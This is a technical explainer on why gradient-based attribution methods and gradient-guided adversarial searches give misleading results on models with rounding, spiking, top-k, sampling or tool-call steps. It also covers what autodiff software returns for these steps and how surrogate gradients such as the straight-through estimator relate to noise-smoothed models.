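# Reliability of gradient-based attribution and auditing in models with discrete or non-smooth components

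## What gradient-based audits compute and why discrete steps are a problem

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. They use derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each input value changes, to compute scores for pixels, words or columns of a table. The same derivatives can guide a search for inputs that make a model fail. A gradient-based audit examines a model using derivatives for either purpose. Many models in use contain discrete components, steps whose output changes only in jumps. A quantized network rounds its internal numbers to save memory and time. A spiking network passes on all-or-nothing pulses. A language model picks one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and an agent built on such a model either calls an outside tool or does not.

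The simplest model with this problem rounds its single input: f(x) = round(x). The output depends entirely on the input, and is 2 at 2.3, 3 at 2.6 and 40 at 40. But the function is piecewise constant, which means its graph is flat between jumps at 2.5, 3.5 and so on. Its derivative, the slope of the graph at a point, is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. An auditor who computes the derivative at 2.3 will get 0, which is the correct value.

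### Gradients and the chain rule

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a chosen output, or of a loss (a number that measures how wrong the output is), with respect to each input value. For an image classifier, the chosen output is usually the score of one class. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, interpret the gradient as how much a tiny change in each pixel would change that score. A derivative is the limit of the ratio of output change to input change as the input change approaches zero, so it does not depend on what the model does a finite distance away.

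Software computes these derivatives with the chain rule. A network is a composition of simple steps, and the derivative of a composition is the product of the derivatives of its steps. If x determines h and h determines f, then df/dx = df/dh · dh/dx. Backpropagation applies this rule from the output back to the input, multiplying the derivatives along each route and adding the products where routes meet. Gradient methods need little computation because one forward and one backward pass give the derivative for every input value.

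The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive steps, so a rounding step, whose derivative is zero wherever it exists, makes the product zero regardless of the other factors. For f(x) = 5 · round(3x), the product is 5 × 0 × 3 = 0. If a second route bypasses the rounding, the gradient reflects only that route. For example, round(x) + 0.1x rises by 1.1 per unit on average, but its derivative is 0.1 wherever it exists. This case is arguably worse for an auditor, because a gradient of 0.1, unlike one of exactly zero, does not look suspicious.

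### Four attribution scores

An attribution gives each input feature a score meant to measure how much that feature contributed to an output. Four formulas are common. In each, F is the model, x is the input and i is the feature.

The plain gradient is for local sensitivity:

∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

Each text token enters the model as a vector of numbers, its embedding. The usual practice is to combine the derivatives for one embedding into a single score by taking the length of that part of the gradient, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes.

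Gradient times input is for turning a sensitivity into a contribution:

xᵢ · ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, this score is wᵢxᵢ, which is exactly what feature i adds to the total. This interpretation is less exact for nonlinear models. Smilkov and colleagues also note that, as a side effect, a pixel with value 0 always scores 0. If black is 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

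Integrated gradients is for dividing up the difference between the output at the input and the output at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined it as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For each feature, the formula averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline (α = 0) to the input (α = 1), then multiplies the average by the change in that feature. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The method is attractive because it satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′). This follows because F depends only on α along the line. By the chain rule, its derivative with respect to α is the sum of the terms under the integrals, and by the fundamental theorem of calculus,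 integrating that derivative from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′).

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of F = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives ½. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both results are complete, but they explain the change in F from different starting points.

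SmoothGrad is for suppressing visual noise. It averages the gradient over n copies of the input, each with fresh random noise ε of standard deviation σ:

(1/n) · Σₖ ∂F(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad after finding that the derivatives for one pixel fluctuated sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the cleanest maps, and using more than 50 samples made little further difference. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth, so their evidence is about legibility and doesn't establish whether the maps match the model.

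### Kinks and jumps

Ordinary networks are not smooth either. Their most common component is the ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Any slope from 0 to 1 is a valid choice at that point, and *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) proves that the network weights for which the choice matters form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn weights have zero probability of being in it.

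Kinks are harmless because a continuous function with kinks changes only between them, so adding up the slopes there recovers the whole change. Half-integers are just as rare as kinks, but a rounded value changes only at half-integers, so the same sum misses the whole change.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the harmless case with F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output differs from the output at the baseline 0. Integrated gradients repairs this: the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. (Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, rework the example and arrive at 2. Completeness exposes the slip, since the output rose by only 1.)

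The repair does not work for jumps. The table below uses a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and SmoothGrad noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Model | Actual change in output | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
| round(x) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| round(x) + 0.1x | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The failure of completeness in the last two rows does not contradict the theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues state their result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which includes round(x), but a footnote adds that the function must also be continuous everywhere. Readers who miss the footnote may think the guarantee covers step functions. This matters in practice because some commercial models are piecewise constant. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues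 (2019) consider loan underwriting, where lenders in the United States must explain individual decisions and many scores come from ensembles of decision trees. These scores are piecewise constant, and they conclude that integrated gradients cannot be applied to them.

SmoothGrad also fails on discrete steps, because it differentiates the model before averaging. Sarpong and Commey describe the signed average, the version above, as the exact gradient of a smoothed function, which is the model's average output when noise is added to its input. This is true for continuous models such as ReLU networks, but not for round(x). With noise of 0.5, the smoothed function is almost a straight ramp, with a slope between 0.98 and 1.02 at every x. Yet every gradient that SmoothGrad samples is 0, and so is their average, because differentiating round(x) discards the jumps that give the smoothed function its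 slope.

Kinks can cause a separate problem when a path runs along one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives a condition for methods of this kind to be well defined, which is that the gradient exists and is continuous. Networks with ReLU or maximum steps may not meet it. For example, suppose a function returns the larger of x₁ and x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). If it is written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with a slope of 0 at the kink, all the credit goes to x₂. If the two variables are swapped in the formula, all the credit goes to x₁. The total is correctly 1 in both cases, whereas a jump makes the total itself wrong.

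Flat stretches also occur in continuous models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), whose derivatives are both zero at (0, 0) even though the output rises once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2. A gradient taken beyond that threshold would reveal the dependence, but no gradient of round(x) would, because its derivative is zero wherever it is defined.

*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) defines a differentiation system as correct if it returns the true derivative for almost every input. A system that returns 0 for rounding meets that standard, so none of this is a software bug.

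### Explaining an output and searching for failures

When an auditor uses a gradient to explain an output, the finding is the gradient or a score computed from it. An auditor searching for failures uses the gradient only to decide where to look next, then runs the model to check whether that was a good place to look.

Such a search usually looks for an adversarial example, an input altered to change the model's prediction while still resembling an ordinary input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the model, which lets the attacker compute gradients of the loss. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can only submit queries and read the returned scores or labels. Black-box attacks need no derivatives, so they can still work when the model has a jump, provided that their trial changes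 are large enough to cross it. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

The standard white-box search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL) )

Here L is the loss for the correct label, ∇ₓL is its input gradient, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. Each step moves every pixel by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then returns the result to the allowed set, typically all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a budget ε. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured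 that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) still treats PGD as the standard test, with 20 steps and three random restarts.

The conjecture compares PGD with other attacks that use gradients, so it does not cover failures that gradients cannot locate. Suppose that a system misbehaves whenever round(x) is 3, that the input is 2.4 and that the budget is 0.2. The input 2.6 is then an adversarial example within the budget. But the gradient at 2.4 is 0, and the sign of 0 is 0, so PGD leaves the input where it was, however many steps it takes. A random start between 2.2 and 2.6 would land in the failing range one time in four, but the gradient would contribute nothing to that. Researchers use the term gradient masking for the general condition in which inputs that change the output exist but the gradients are of little use for finding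 them.

Search and attribution therefore go wrong in different ways. When a search succeeds, the auditor doesn't have to trust the gradient, because they can run the altered input through the real system and confirm that it fails. An unsuccessful search is evidence of safety only to the extent that the gradients were informative. Even a convincing attribution has no built-in check like the one for a successful search, so the auditor has to supply one.

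### The deployed function and faithfulness

That check compares the attribution with the deployed function, which is the input-output behaviour of the system as it actually runs, with every discrete component in place. This means testing the rounded network rather than the full-precision one it was made from, or the agent with its tool calls rather than the language model alone. Faithfulness is agreement between an attribution and how the deployed function responds when someone changes the input. A finite-change test measures that response by altering or removing part of the input by a stated amount, rerunning the deployed function and recording the change in output. Ferrando and colleagues give the simplest version for language models, which deletes one token and measures how far the probability of the predicted word falls.

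The size of the input change matters when the output moves in jumps. At x = 2.3, raising the input of the rounding model by 0.1 changes nothing and raising it by 0.3 changes the output by 1, so an attribution of zero is faithful to the first change and unfaithful to the second. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more general objection to finite-change tests. An image with pixels removed may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. They found no empirical test that could separate this artefact from a fault in the model or in the attribution method. The objection limits what a finite-change test can show about ordinary inputs, but the gradient is no better in this case, since a zero derivative on a staircase function gives no information about ordinary inputs either.

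Interpreting a gradient in an audit requires knowing which function it is the derivative of and whether that is the function under audit. The plain gradient of round(x) is the derivative of the right function, but it is zero on each flat step and gives no information about what happens beyond that step. Engineers often replace the zero with the slope of a smoother function, called a surrogate gradient. This slope is informative, but it may describe a different model from the one deployed.

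## Finding the discrete steps and what the software returns for them

To audit a system with discrete components, the auditor first traces the path from input to output and lists every step that is not smooth. For each of these steps, the auditor needs both the true derivative and the value that the software returns, because the two can differ. The software is automatic differentiation, the part of a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow that applies the chain rule to a program.

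### Tracing the path

PyTorch records a model's operations as it runs, then works backwards through that record to compute the gradient. According to PyTorch's manual page *Autograd mechanics*, the record is rebuilt on every run, which lets a program take different branches for different inputs. The gradient covers only the branch that ran. If a program returns 10x when x is positive and 3 otherwise, the record for x = 1 contains the multiplication by 10 but not the comparison.

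Each recorded result links to the operation that produced it, so an auditor can list the operations by following these links back from the output. The discrete steps the auditor is looking for are the most likely to be missing from this list. A conversion to integers or a call to an outside program breaks the chain of links, and so does anything that runs in "no-grad" mode, which switches the recording off. The auditor therefore also has to read the code that runs the model. The model should be in evaluation mode, because some layers behave differently in training (dropout, for example, switches units off at random).

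The table covers eight common steps. The derivative is with respect to the step's own input, except in the row for rounded weights.

| Step | True derivative | What automatic differentiation returns | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive ones, undefined at 0 | The same, with 0 at 0 | Usually nothing |
| Rounded weights | With respect to the model's input, the rounded weight | The same | Nothing |
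| Rounded activations | 0, undefined at the jumps | 0 from plain rounding; 1 within the allowed range from simulated quantization | With 0, the effect of every jump; with 1, the flat stretches |
| Spikes | 0, undefined at the firing threshold | 0 or no gradient, unless the code supplies a surrogate | How close the neuron was to the threshold |
| Top-k selection (keeping the k largest values) | 1 for a selected value, 0 for the others; 0 for the choice itself | The same for the values, no gradient for the choice | The effect of a different selection |
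| Token lookup | Undefined, because nothing lies between two tokens | A gradient for the token's embedding, none for the token | The effect of swapping the token |
| Sampling one of several options | 0 for a single draw with the random numbers held fixed; usually not 0 for the average output | 0, no gradient or an error | The shift in the probabilities |
| External calls | Depends on the outside program, and often undefined | No gradient, because the result enters as a constant | Every effect that passes through the call |

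PyTorch keeps its gradient rules for single operations in a table of derivatives. Its top-k function returns the largest values and their positions, but only the values carry a gradient. Suppose a model compares two scores, 0.51 and 0.49, and returns 10 if the first is larger and 2 if the second is. Lowering the first score by 0.03 changes the output from 10 to 2, but neither score receives a gradient. Some models multiply the chosen result by its score, which gives 5.1 here. The first score then has a gradient of 10, which is correct until that score falls below the second and the output drops from about 4.9 to about 1.

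Niculae, Corro and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* that large language models still split text into tokens in a separate preprocessing step. This step comes before the model's first layer, and automatic differentiation goes back only as far as the embeddings.

When a system samples, the auditor has to choose between differentiating a single run and differentiating the average output. Suppose a system returns 10 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and 0 otherwise. On each run, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and returns 10 if the number is below p. With that number held fixed, the output is flat in x except for one jump, so its derivative is 0 away from the jump. The average output is 10p, which has a slope of 2.5 at x = 0. Niculae and colleagues write such an average as the sum of each option's output times its probability. The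 probabilities usually vary smoothly with the input, even though the options are discrete, but the derivative of a single run leaves out this variation.

PyTorch's documentation isn't a reliable guide to what happens at a random step, so running a two-line test is safer. According to *Autograd mechanics*, random functions count as non-differentiable and raise an error in the backward pass. In Android's copy of PyTorch's derivative table, however, drawing from a normal distribution returns a gradient of 0 for the mean. The draw is the mean plus noise, so its derivative with respect to the mean is 1 when the noise is held fixed, and PyTorch does return 1 if the programmer writes out the addition.

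### Rounded weights and rounded activations

A quantized network can round its weights, which are fixed after training, or its activations, which each layer computes from the input and passes on. The two have very different effects on the input gradient. Roth, Schindler and colleagues (2020), in *Resource-Efficient Neural Networks for Embedded Systems*, write a layer as

a = Wx + b, followed by φ(a)

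where W holds the weights, b is a constant offset called the bias, and φ is a function such as ReLU. If Q stands for rounding, then rounding the weights changes the layer to φ(Q(W)x + b). The matrix Q(W) does not depend on x, so it is a constant like any other. The layer remains continuous, and the derivative of Q never enters the chain rule for the input. For example, rounding a weight of 0.37 to the nearest tenth turns 0.37x into 0.4x, which has a slope of 0.4. If all the other steps are continuous too, the network's output is a continuous function of its input and its gradient can be exact.

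Rounding the activations gives Q(φ(Wx + b)), so the rounded value depends on x. If a layer computes 0.37x and rounds the result to the nearest tenth, its output jumps by 0.1 each time x rises by about 0.27, and its slope is 0 in between. The extreme case is the sign activation, which returns 1 if its input is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. Roth and colleagues built a speech-enhancement system with one-bit weights and activations that needed 1/32 of the memory and ran about ten times faster, with a negligible loss of quality.

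Weight rounding is a problem for training, which needs the derivative with respect to the weight w before rounding, because the product Q(w)x is a staircase as a function of w. An auditor who differentiates with respect to x does not have this problem, although writing on quantization often describes weight rounding as a problem for gradients.

However, the gradient is exact only if the auditor loads the rounded weights. The full-precision copy of the network is often easier to differentiate, but its gradient is that of a different function. Suppose that three hidden units each pass on x, and that the output layer multiplies them by 0.14, 0.14 and −0.26. The full-precision output is 0.02x. Rounding the weights to tenths gives 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3, so the deployed output is −0.1x. An auditor who differentiates the full-precision copy will conclude that raising x raises the output, but in the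 deployed network it lowers the output. How often such sign errors occur in trained networks is an empirical question.

Computers round every activation because they store numbers with finite precision. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, which is usually too small to matter. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the gap is 1/128, about the same as the spacing of an 8-bit grid from −1 to 1. PyTorch passes gradients through a conversion to bfloat16 unchanged, as if there were no rounding. The resulting gradient describes a network without these steps, so it predicts the effect of an input change well only when the change is large enough to cross many of them.

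### The same rounding with different gradients

*Autograd mechanics* lists the rules PyTorch follows when a function is not smooth. If the derivative exists at a point, PyTorch uses it. At a kink in a convex function such as ReLU, it uses the valid slope closest to zero, so it returns a derivative of 0 for ReLU at 0. In most other cases it extends the derivative by continuity from neighbouring points, and if several values are possible, it picks one arbitrarily.

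Under these rules, the derivative of plain rounding is 0, and Gemfury's copy of the derivative table also lists 0 for truncation and sign. The result is 0 even at a jump, where no derivative exists. In *Torch.round() gradient*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user differentiates the rounding function at exactly 1.5 and gets 0.

Simulated quantization behaves differently. It imitates a low-precision model while still storing ordinary floating-point numbers, mostly so that engineers can train the model to tolerate rounding. PyTorch's manual page for one such function, *torch.fake quantize per tensor affine*, gives an example that rounds to multiples of 0.1 and clips negative values to 0, so 0.3973 becomes 0.4 and −1.0780 becomes 0. Debian's *test_workflow_ops.py*, a copy of PyTorch's own test code, contains the reference gradient calculation, which leaves the incoming gradient unchanged wherever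 the rounded value falls inside the allowed range and sets it to zero elsewhere. This is a clipped straight-through estimator (STE), a surrogate gradient that treats rounding as the identity within that range.

For 0.3973, the simulated quantizer therefore returns a gradient of 1. A programmer who divides by 0.1, rounds and multiplies by 0.1 gets the same output, 0.4, with a gradient of 0. The two programs have identical outputs near this input, and their true derivative there is 0. NVIDIA's *pytorch-quantization* documentation likewise defines the backward pass of its quantization functions as the STE. A nonzero gradient from a quantized model is not evidence that the model is continuous, so an auditor has to find out which rounding function the code calls.

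Models that run in true integer arithmetic give no gradient, because PyTorch attaches gradients only to floating-point and complex numbers. The blog post *Why Autograd Needs Floats, Not Ints* explains that a single conversion to integers stops the gradient from passing back through it to earlier steps. Any gradient that remains comes from paths that bypass the conversion, as with round(x) + 0.1x.

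Some functions with jumps have a nonzero gradient. For example, as x increases, the remainder of x after division by 1 repeatedly climbs from 0 towards 1 and drops back to 0. PyTorch returns a gradient of 1, which is the true derivative between jumps. An auditor who extrapolates from this gradient would expect the output to rise by 5 when x rises by 5, but the output is unchanged.

Rounding also makes ties common, because activations on an 8-bit grid have at most 256 possible values. PyTorch has several functions that return the larger of two numbers, and they split the gradient differently at a tie. In Android's copy of the table, `maximum` assigns half the gradient to each number, whereas `fmax` assigns all of it to the first. Ties can also produce a wrong gradient. The median of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 stays at 2 if any one of the 2s moves slightly, so its derivative with respect to each 2 is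 0. One of PyTorch's median functions nevertheless assigns a gradient of 1 to one of the 2s, which a comment in the table describes as "in theory incorrect".

### What is proved about automatic differentiation

Even a program with no jumps can get a wrong gradient. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, discuss a standard example:

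f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). For positive x, the second term is 0 and f(x) = x. For negative x, the first term is 0 and f(x) = −(−x) = x. The slope of f is therefore 1 everywhere, including at 0. Applying the chain rule at 0 gives ReLU'(0) + ReLU'(0), because the minus signs in the second term cancel. PyTorch and TensorFlow set ReLU'(0) = 0, so they return 0 instead of 1.

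Changing the convention doesn't solve this, because no single value of ReLU'(0) works for every program. Setting it to 1 here gives a slope of 2, and only ½ gives the correct slope. But the program ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(x) is 0 for every x, and with ReLU'(0) = ½ its computed slope at 0 is ¼ − ½ = −¼.

When the function itself has a kink, the valid slopes at that point form a range called the Clarke subdifferential. Software can also return a slope outside this range. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) gives the example of 2ReLU(x) − ⅓ReLU(−x), whose slope is ⅓ to the left of 0 and 2 to the right. Any value from ⅓ to 2 would be valid at 0, but backpropagation returns 0.

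These errors occur at isolated points, but Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) showed that the usual argument for ignoring them, that such points are too rare to matter, needs more care. If an inner function always returns ½ and the outer function has a kink at ½, every input lands on the kink. In a more exotic example, built from a fractal called the Cantor set, the inner function has slope 0 and the composition has slope 2 across half of the input range. The chain rule cannot give 2 there, because it multiplies the outer function's slope by 0.

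To exclude such cases, they restrict the guarantee to functions that split the input space into regions with well-behaved boundaries and follow one analytic formula in each region. (An analytic function equals its own Taylor series near every point.) Nearly all the functions in deep learning qualify. For any program made of constants, inputs, such functions and if-then-else branches, they prove that automatic differentiation returns the true derivative at almost every input, as long as the framework assigns each built-in function a suitable derivative. PyTorch and TensorFlow do not always do this. Both frameworks give the square root an infinite slope at 0, so for the program √(x · 0), which is always 0, they multiply 0 by infinity and return "not a number" at every x.

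Rounding meets the theorem's conditions because it is constant on each unit interval, and the guaranteed gradient is 0. But 0 is also the correct gradient of 1000 · round(x) and of a program that ignores x, so an auditor cannot tell the three apart by their gradients, even with a more accurate differentiation system.

The phrase "almost every input" hides another gap. It allows errors on any set of measure zero, and a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, which together have measure zero. The theorem is thus compatible with an error at every input that a computer can accept. To see how this could happen, imagine a machine whose only numbers are 0 and 1, and this program:

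½ · [ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x)]

It computes x − ½, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But the software returns a slope of ½ at x = 0, where the first pair of terms contributes 0 instead of 1, and at x = 1, where the second pair does. Lee, Park and Aiken give a general version for which the software can return any wrong slope the programmer chooses, at every number a real machine can represent.

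Nobody writes networks like that, and their main results for ordinary networks are reassuring. These results concern gradients with respect to a network's parameters (its weights and biases). If every neuron has its own bias, automatic differentiation returns the true derivative wherever one exists. The share of parameter settings at which none exists is at most n/|M|, where n is the total number of kinks in the activation functions and |M| is the number of values a parameter can take. This bound holds because, with everything else fixed, at most one value of a neuron's bias puts the neuron exactly on a given kink. For a network with a million ReLUs and 32-bit parameters, the bound is about 0.02 percent. With 16-bit parameters the formula gives about 15, which is useless as a bound because a share can't exceed 1.

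Several conditions limit how far an auditor can rely on these results. The activation functions must be continuous, which excludes rounding and spikes. The results may not apply to networks with max-pooling or with connections that bypass a ReLU, and convolutional layers usually share one bias among many outputs, which violates the bias condition. The proofs also assume arithmetic without rounding errors, and the 2021 experiments on ReLU'(0) suggest that this assumption matters. Lee, Park and Aiken report that those experiments estimated the share of 32-bit parameter settings at which choosing 1 instead of 0 for ReLU'(0) changes the computed gradient. The estimate was exactly 0 when the software calculated in 64-bit precision, but with 32 or 16 bits it was often large and sometimes reached 1.

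Biases do not ensure correct input gradients in the same way. The standard example can be written as ReLU(x + b₁) − ReLU(−x + b₂), with both biases equal to 0. At x = 0, this network has no derivative with respect to b₁, so it falls under the theorem's non-differentiable cases, where a true derivative is not guaranteed. The derivative with respect to x does exist there and equals 1, but the software returns 0.

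Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, study input gradients directly, accounting for rounding errors. They prove that for almost any choice of outputs and almost any choice of gradients, some network produces exactly those outputs on a wide range of floating-point inputs while automatic differentiation returns exactly those gradients. For example, the gradients can be zero everywhere. The result holds for ReLU, tanh, GELU and other common activation functions, in formats from 64 bits down to 8.

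Two networks with identical outputs can have unrelated gradients because floating-point inputs are isolated points, and the outputs at those points do not determine a slope between them. Backpropagation instead computes the gradient from the weights and the order of the multiplications. The proof constructs such networks by hand and gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce them. Park and colleagues suggest that a developer might want one to keep gradients from leaking information to attackers. The same design would defeat an auditor who looked only at gradients, but not one who changed the input and reran the network.

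## Choosing a surrogate gradient and knowing what it measures

A surrogate gradient affects only the backward pass, so the model's outputs stay the same. But the engineer must choose which smoother function supplies the slope, and two reasonable choices can produce gradients with opposite signs at the same input.

### Computing a surrogate gradient

Consider a spiking unit with one input x and an internal value a = 2x. The unit returns s = 1 if a is above a threshold of 1 and s = 0 otherwise, and the model's output is f = 3s. At x = 0.4, the forward pass gives a = 0.8, s = 0 and f = 0. The backward pass then multiplies three derivatives:

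df/dx = df/ds · ds/da · da/dx = 3 · ds/da · 2

The middle factor is 0, so the gradient is 0. A surrogate replaces only that factor. In the table, z = a − 1 is the distance from the threshold, and σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

| Replacement for ds/da | Formula | Gradient at x = 0.4 | Gradient at x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true derivative) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STE | 1 | 6 | 6 |
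| Clipped STE | 1 if z is between −0.5 and 0.5, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Sigmoid derivative, β = 1 | β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)) | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid derivative, β = 10 | the same | 6.3 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid derivative, β = 100 | the same | 0.000001 | about 0 |

The identity version is the oldest of these. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They also tried multiplying the gradient by the derivative of the sigmoid, but got better results without it. Attackers use the same kind of substitution to search for adversarial examples, both in a general technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and in attacks on spiking networks.

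The steepness β controls how near the threshold a unit must be to pass on a noticeable gradient. The sigmoid derivative peaks at β/4 on the threshold and drops below 3 percent of that peak once z is more than 5/β away. A small β gives every unit some gradient. With a large β, the few units that are about to change get a large gradient and the others get almost none. The softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is the counterpart of the sigmoid for a choice among several options.

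A surrogate can be hard to spot in code. A programmer can write rounding as x + (round(x) − x) and switch off gradient recording for the part in brackets. The forward pass then returns round(x), but the backward pass treats the bracketed part as a constant and gives a derivative of 1. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which explains video classifiers by replacing frames, uses this construction with the softmax as x. Niculae and colleagues recommend a custom function with separate forward and backward rules, and warn that automatic gradient checks cannot test it because the gradient is technically incorrect. They suggest checking the code against the formula the programmer intended. This test can show that the code implements the chosen surrogate, but not whether the surrogate was a good choice.

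### When a surrogate is an exact derivative

These slopes are less arbitrary than the table suggests, because noise turns a jump into a ramp. Let U be uniform noise between −½ and ½, and consider round(x + U) at x = 2.3. The noisy value lies between 1.8 and 2.8. It rounds to 2 with probability 0.7 and to 3 with probability 0.3, so the average output is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3. In general, if x lies a fraction r of the way from an integer n to n + 1, it rounds up with probability r, and the average is

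(1 − r) · n + r · (n + 1) = n + r = x

The average of round(x + U) is therefore x. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so the identity STE is the exact derivative of the noisy unit's average output. On a grid with spacing 0.1, the noise needs a width of 0.1. *Draw Once* (2026) proves this result and also proves that, among noise distributions that stay within half a grid step on either side, only the uniform one makes the average equal x for every x.

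This also connects the STE to the rounding step without noise. Agustsson and Theis (2020), in *Universally Quantized Neural Compression*, show that for a function h, the slope of the average of h(x + U) is

h(x + ½) − h(x − ½)

The formula holds even where h has no useful derivative, because the average is an integral of h over an interval of width one, and moving x only adds a thin slice at one end and removes one at the other. For rounding at 2.3, the formula gives round(2.8) − round(1.8) = 3 − 2 = 1. So the STE correctly measures how much the rounded output changes when the input moves by one full grid step, centred on the current value. It is wrong for smaller moves, most of which don't change the output.

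The other surrogates in the table correspond to other kinds of noise. If uniform noise between −1 and 1 is added to the input x of the sign function, the average output is x when x is between −1 and 1, and ±1 outside that range. The clipped STE uses the derivative of this average as its gradient. *Additive Noise Annealing and Approximation Properties of Quantized Neural Networks* (2019) therefore describes this STE as applying no noise in the forward pass and uniform noise in the backward pass.

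Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the Theoretical Underpinnings of Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, consider a spiking neuron that fires at random with probability σ(βz). Its average output is that probability, and the slope of the average is β · σ(βz) · (1 − σ(βz)), which exactly matches the sigmoid surrogate if the surrogate is as steep as the neuron's firing curve. At x = 0.4 with β = 10, such a neuron fires 12 percent of the time, and the gradient of 6.3 is the rate at which its average contribution to f rises.

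When noise blurs a step from 0 to 1, the slope of the average equals the probability density of the noise. A surrogate for a spike therefore implies a choice of noise if the area under its curve is 1. No noise distribution produces the identity STE on a single threshold, because an average of zeros and ones can't keep rising by 1 per unit. This is an exception to what Yang and Aamodt (2025) suggest in *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information*, that every STE implies some form of smoothing. Another common surrogate, 1/(1 + k|z|)², peaks at 1 for any k and has an area of 2/k, so with k = 10 it accounts for only a fifth of the real jump. In training, the learning rate can compensate, but an attribution built on that surrogate will be too small.

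The choice of steepness β thus determines the size of change that the surrogate gradient measures. Suppose one unit adds 1 to the output when x exceeds 0.1 and another subtracts 2 when x exceeds 0.3. Starting from x = 0, an increase of 0.2 raises the output by 1, but an increase of 0.4 lowers it by 1. The sigmoid surrogate gives +2.0 with β = 20 and −0.3 with β = 5. Both are correct, because each is the exact slope of the average output when the noise corresponding to that β is added to x. The standard deviation of that noise is about 1.8/β, which is 0.09 for β = 20 and 0.36 for β = 5. An auditor who knows what size of change matters can use this relation to pick β. One who doesn't should at least try several values and report any score that changes sign.

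### Errors in networks with several layers

The equivalence holds for the average output of one unit, or a weighted sum of such outputs, but a nonlinear step afterwards is enough to break it. Take f = round(x)² at x = 2.3. With the uniform noise, the output is 4 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3, and the average output has slope 9 − 4 = 5. Backpropagation with the STE gives 2 · round(x) · 1 = 4. Agustsson and Theis note that this kind of approximation would be exact if the later function were locally linear.

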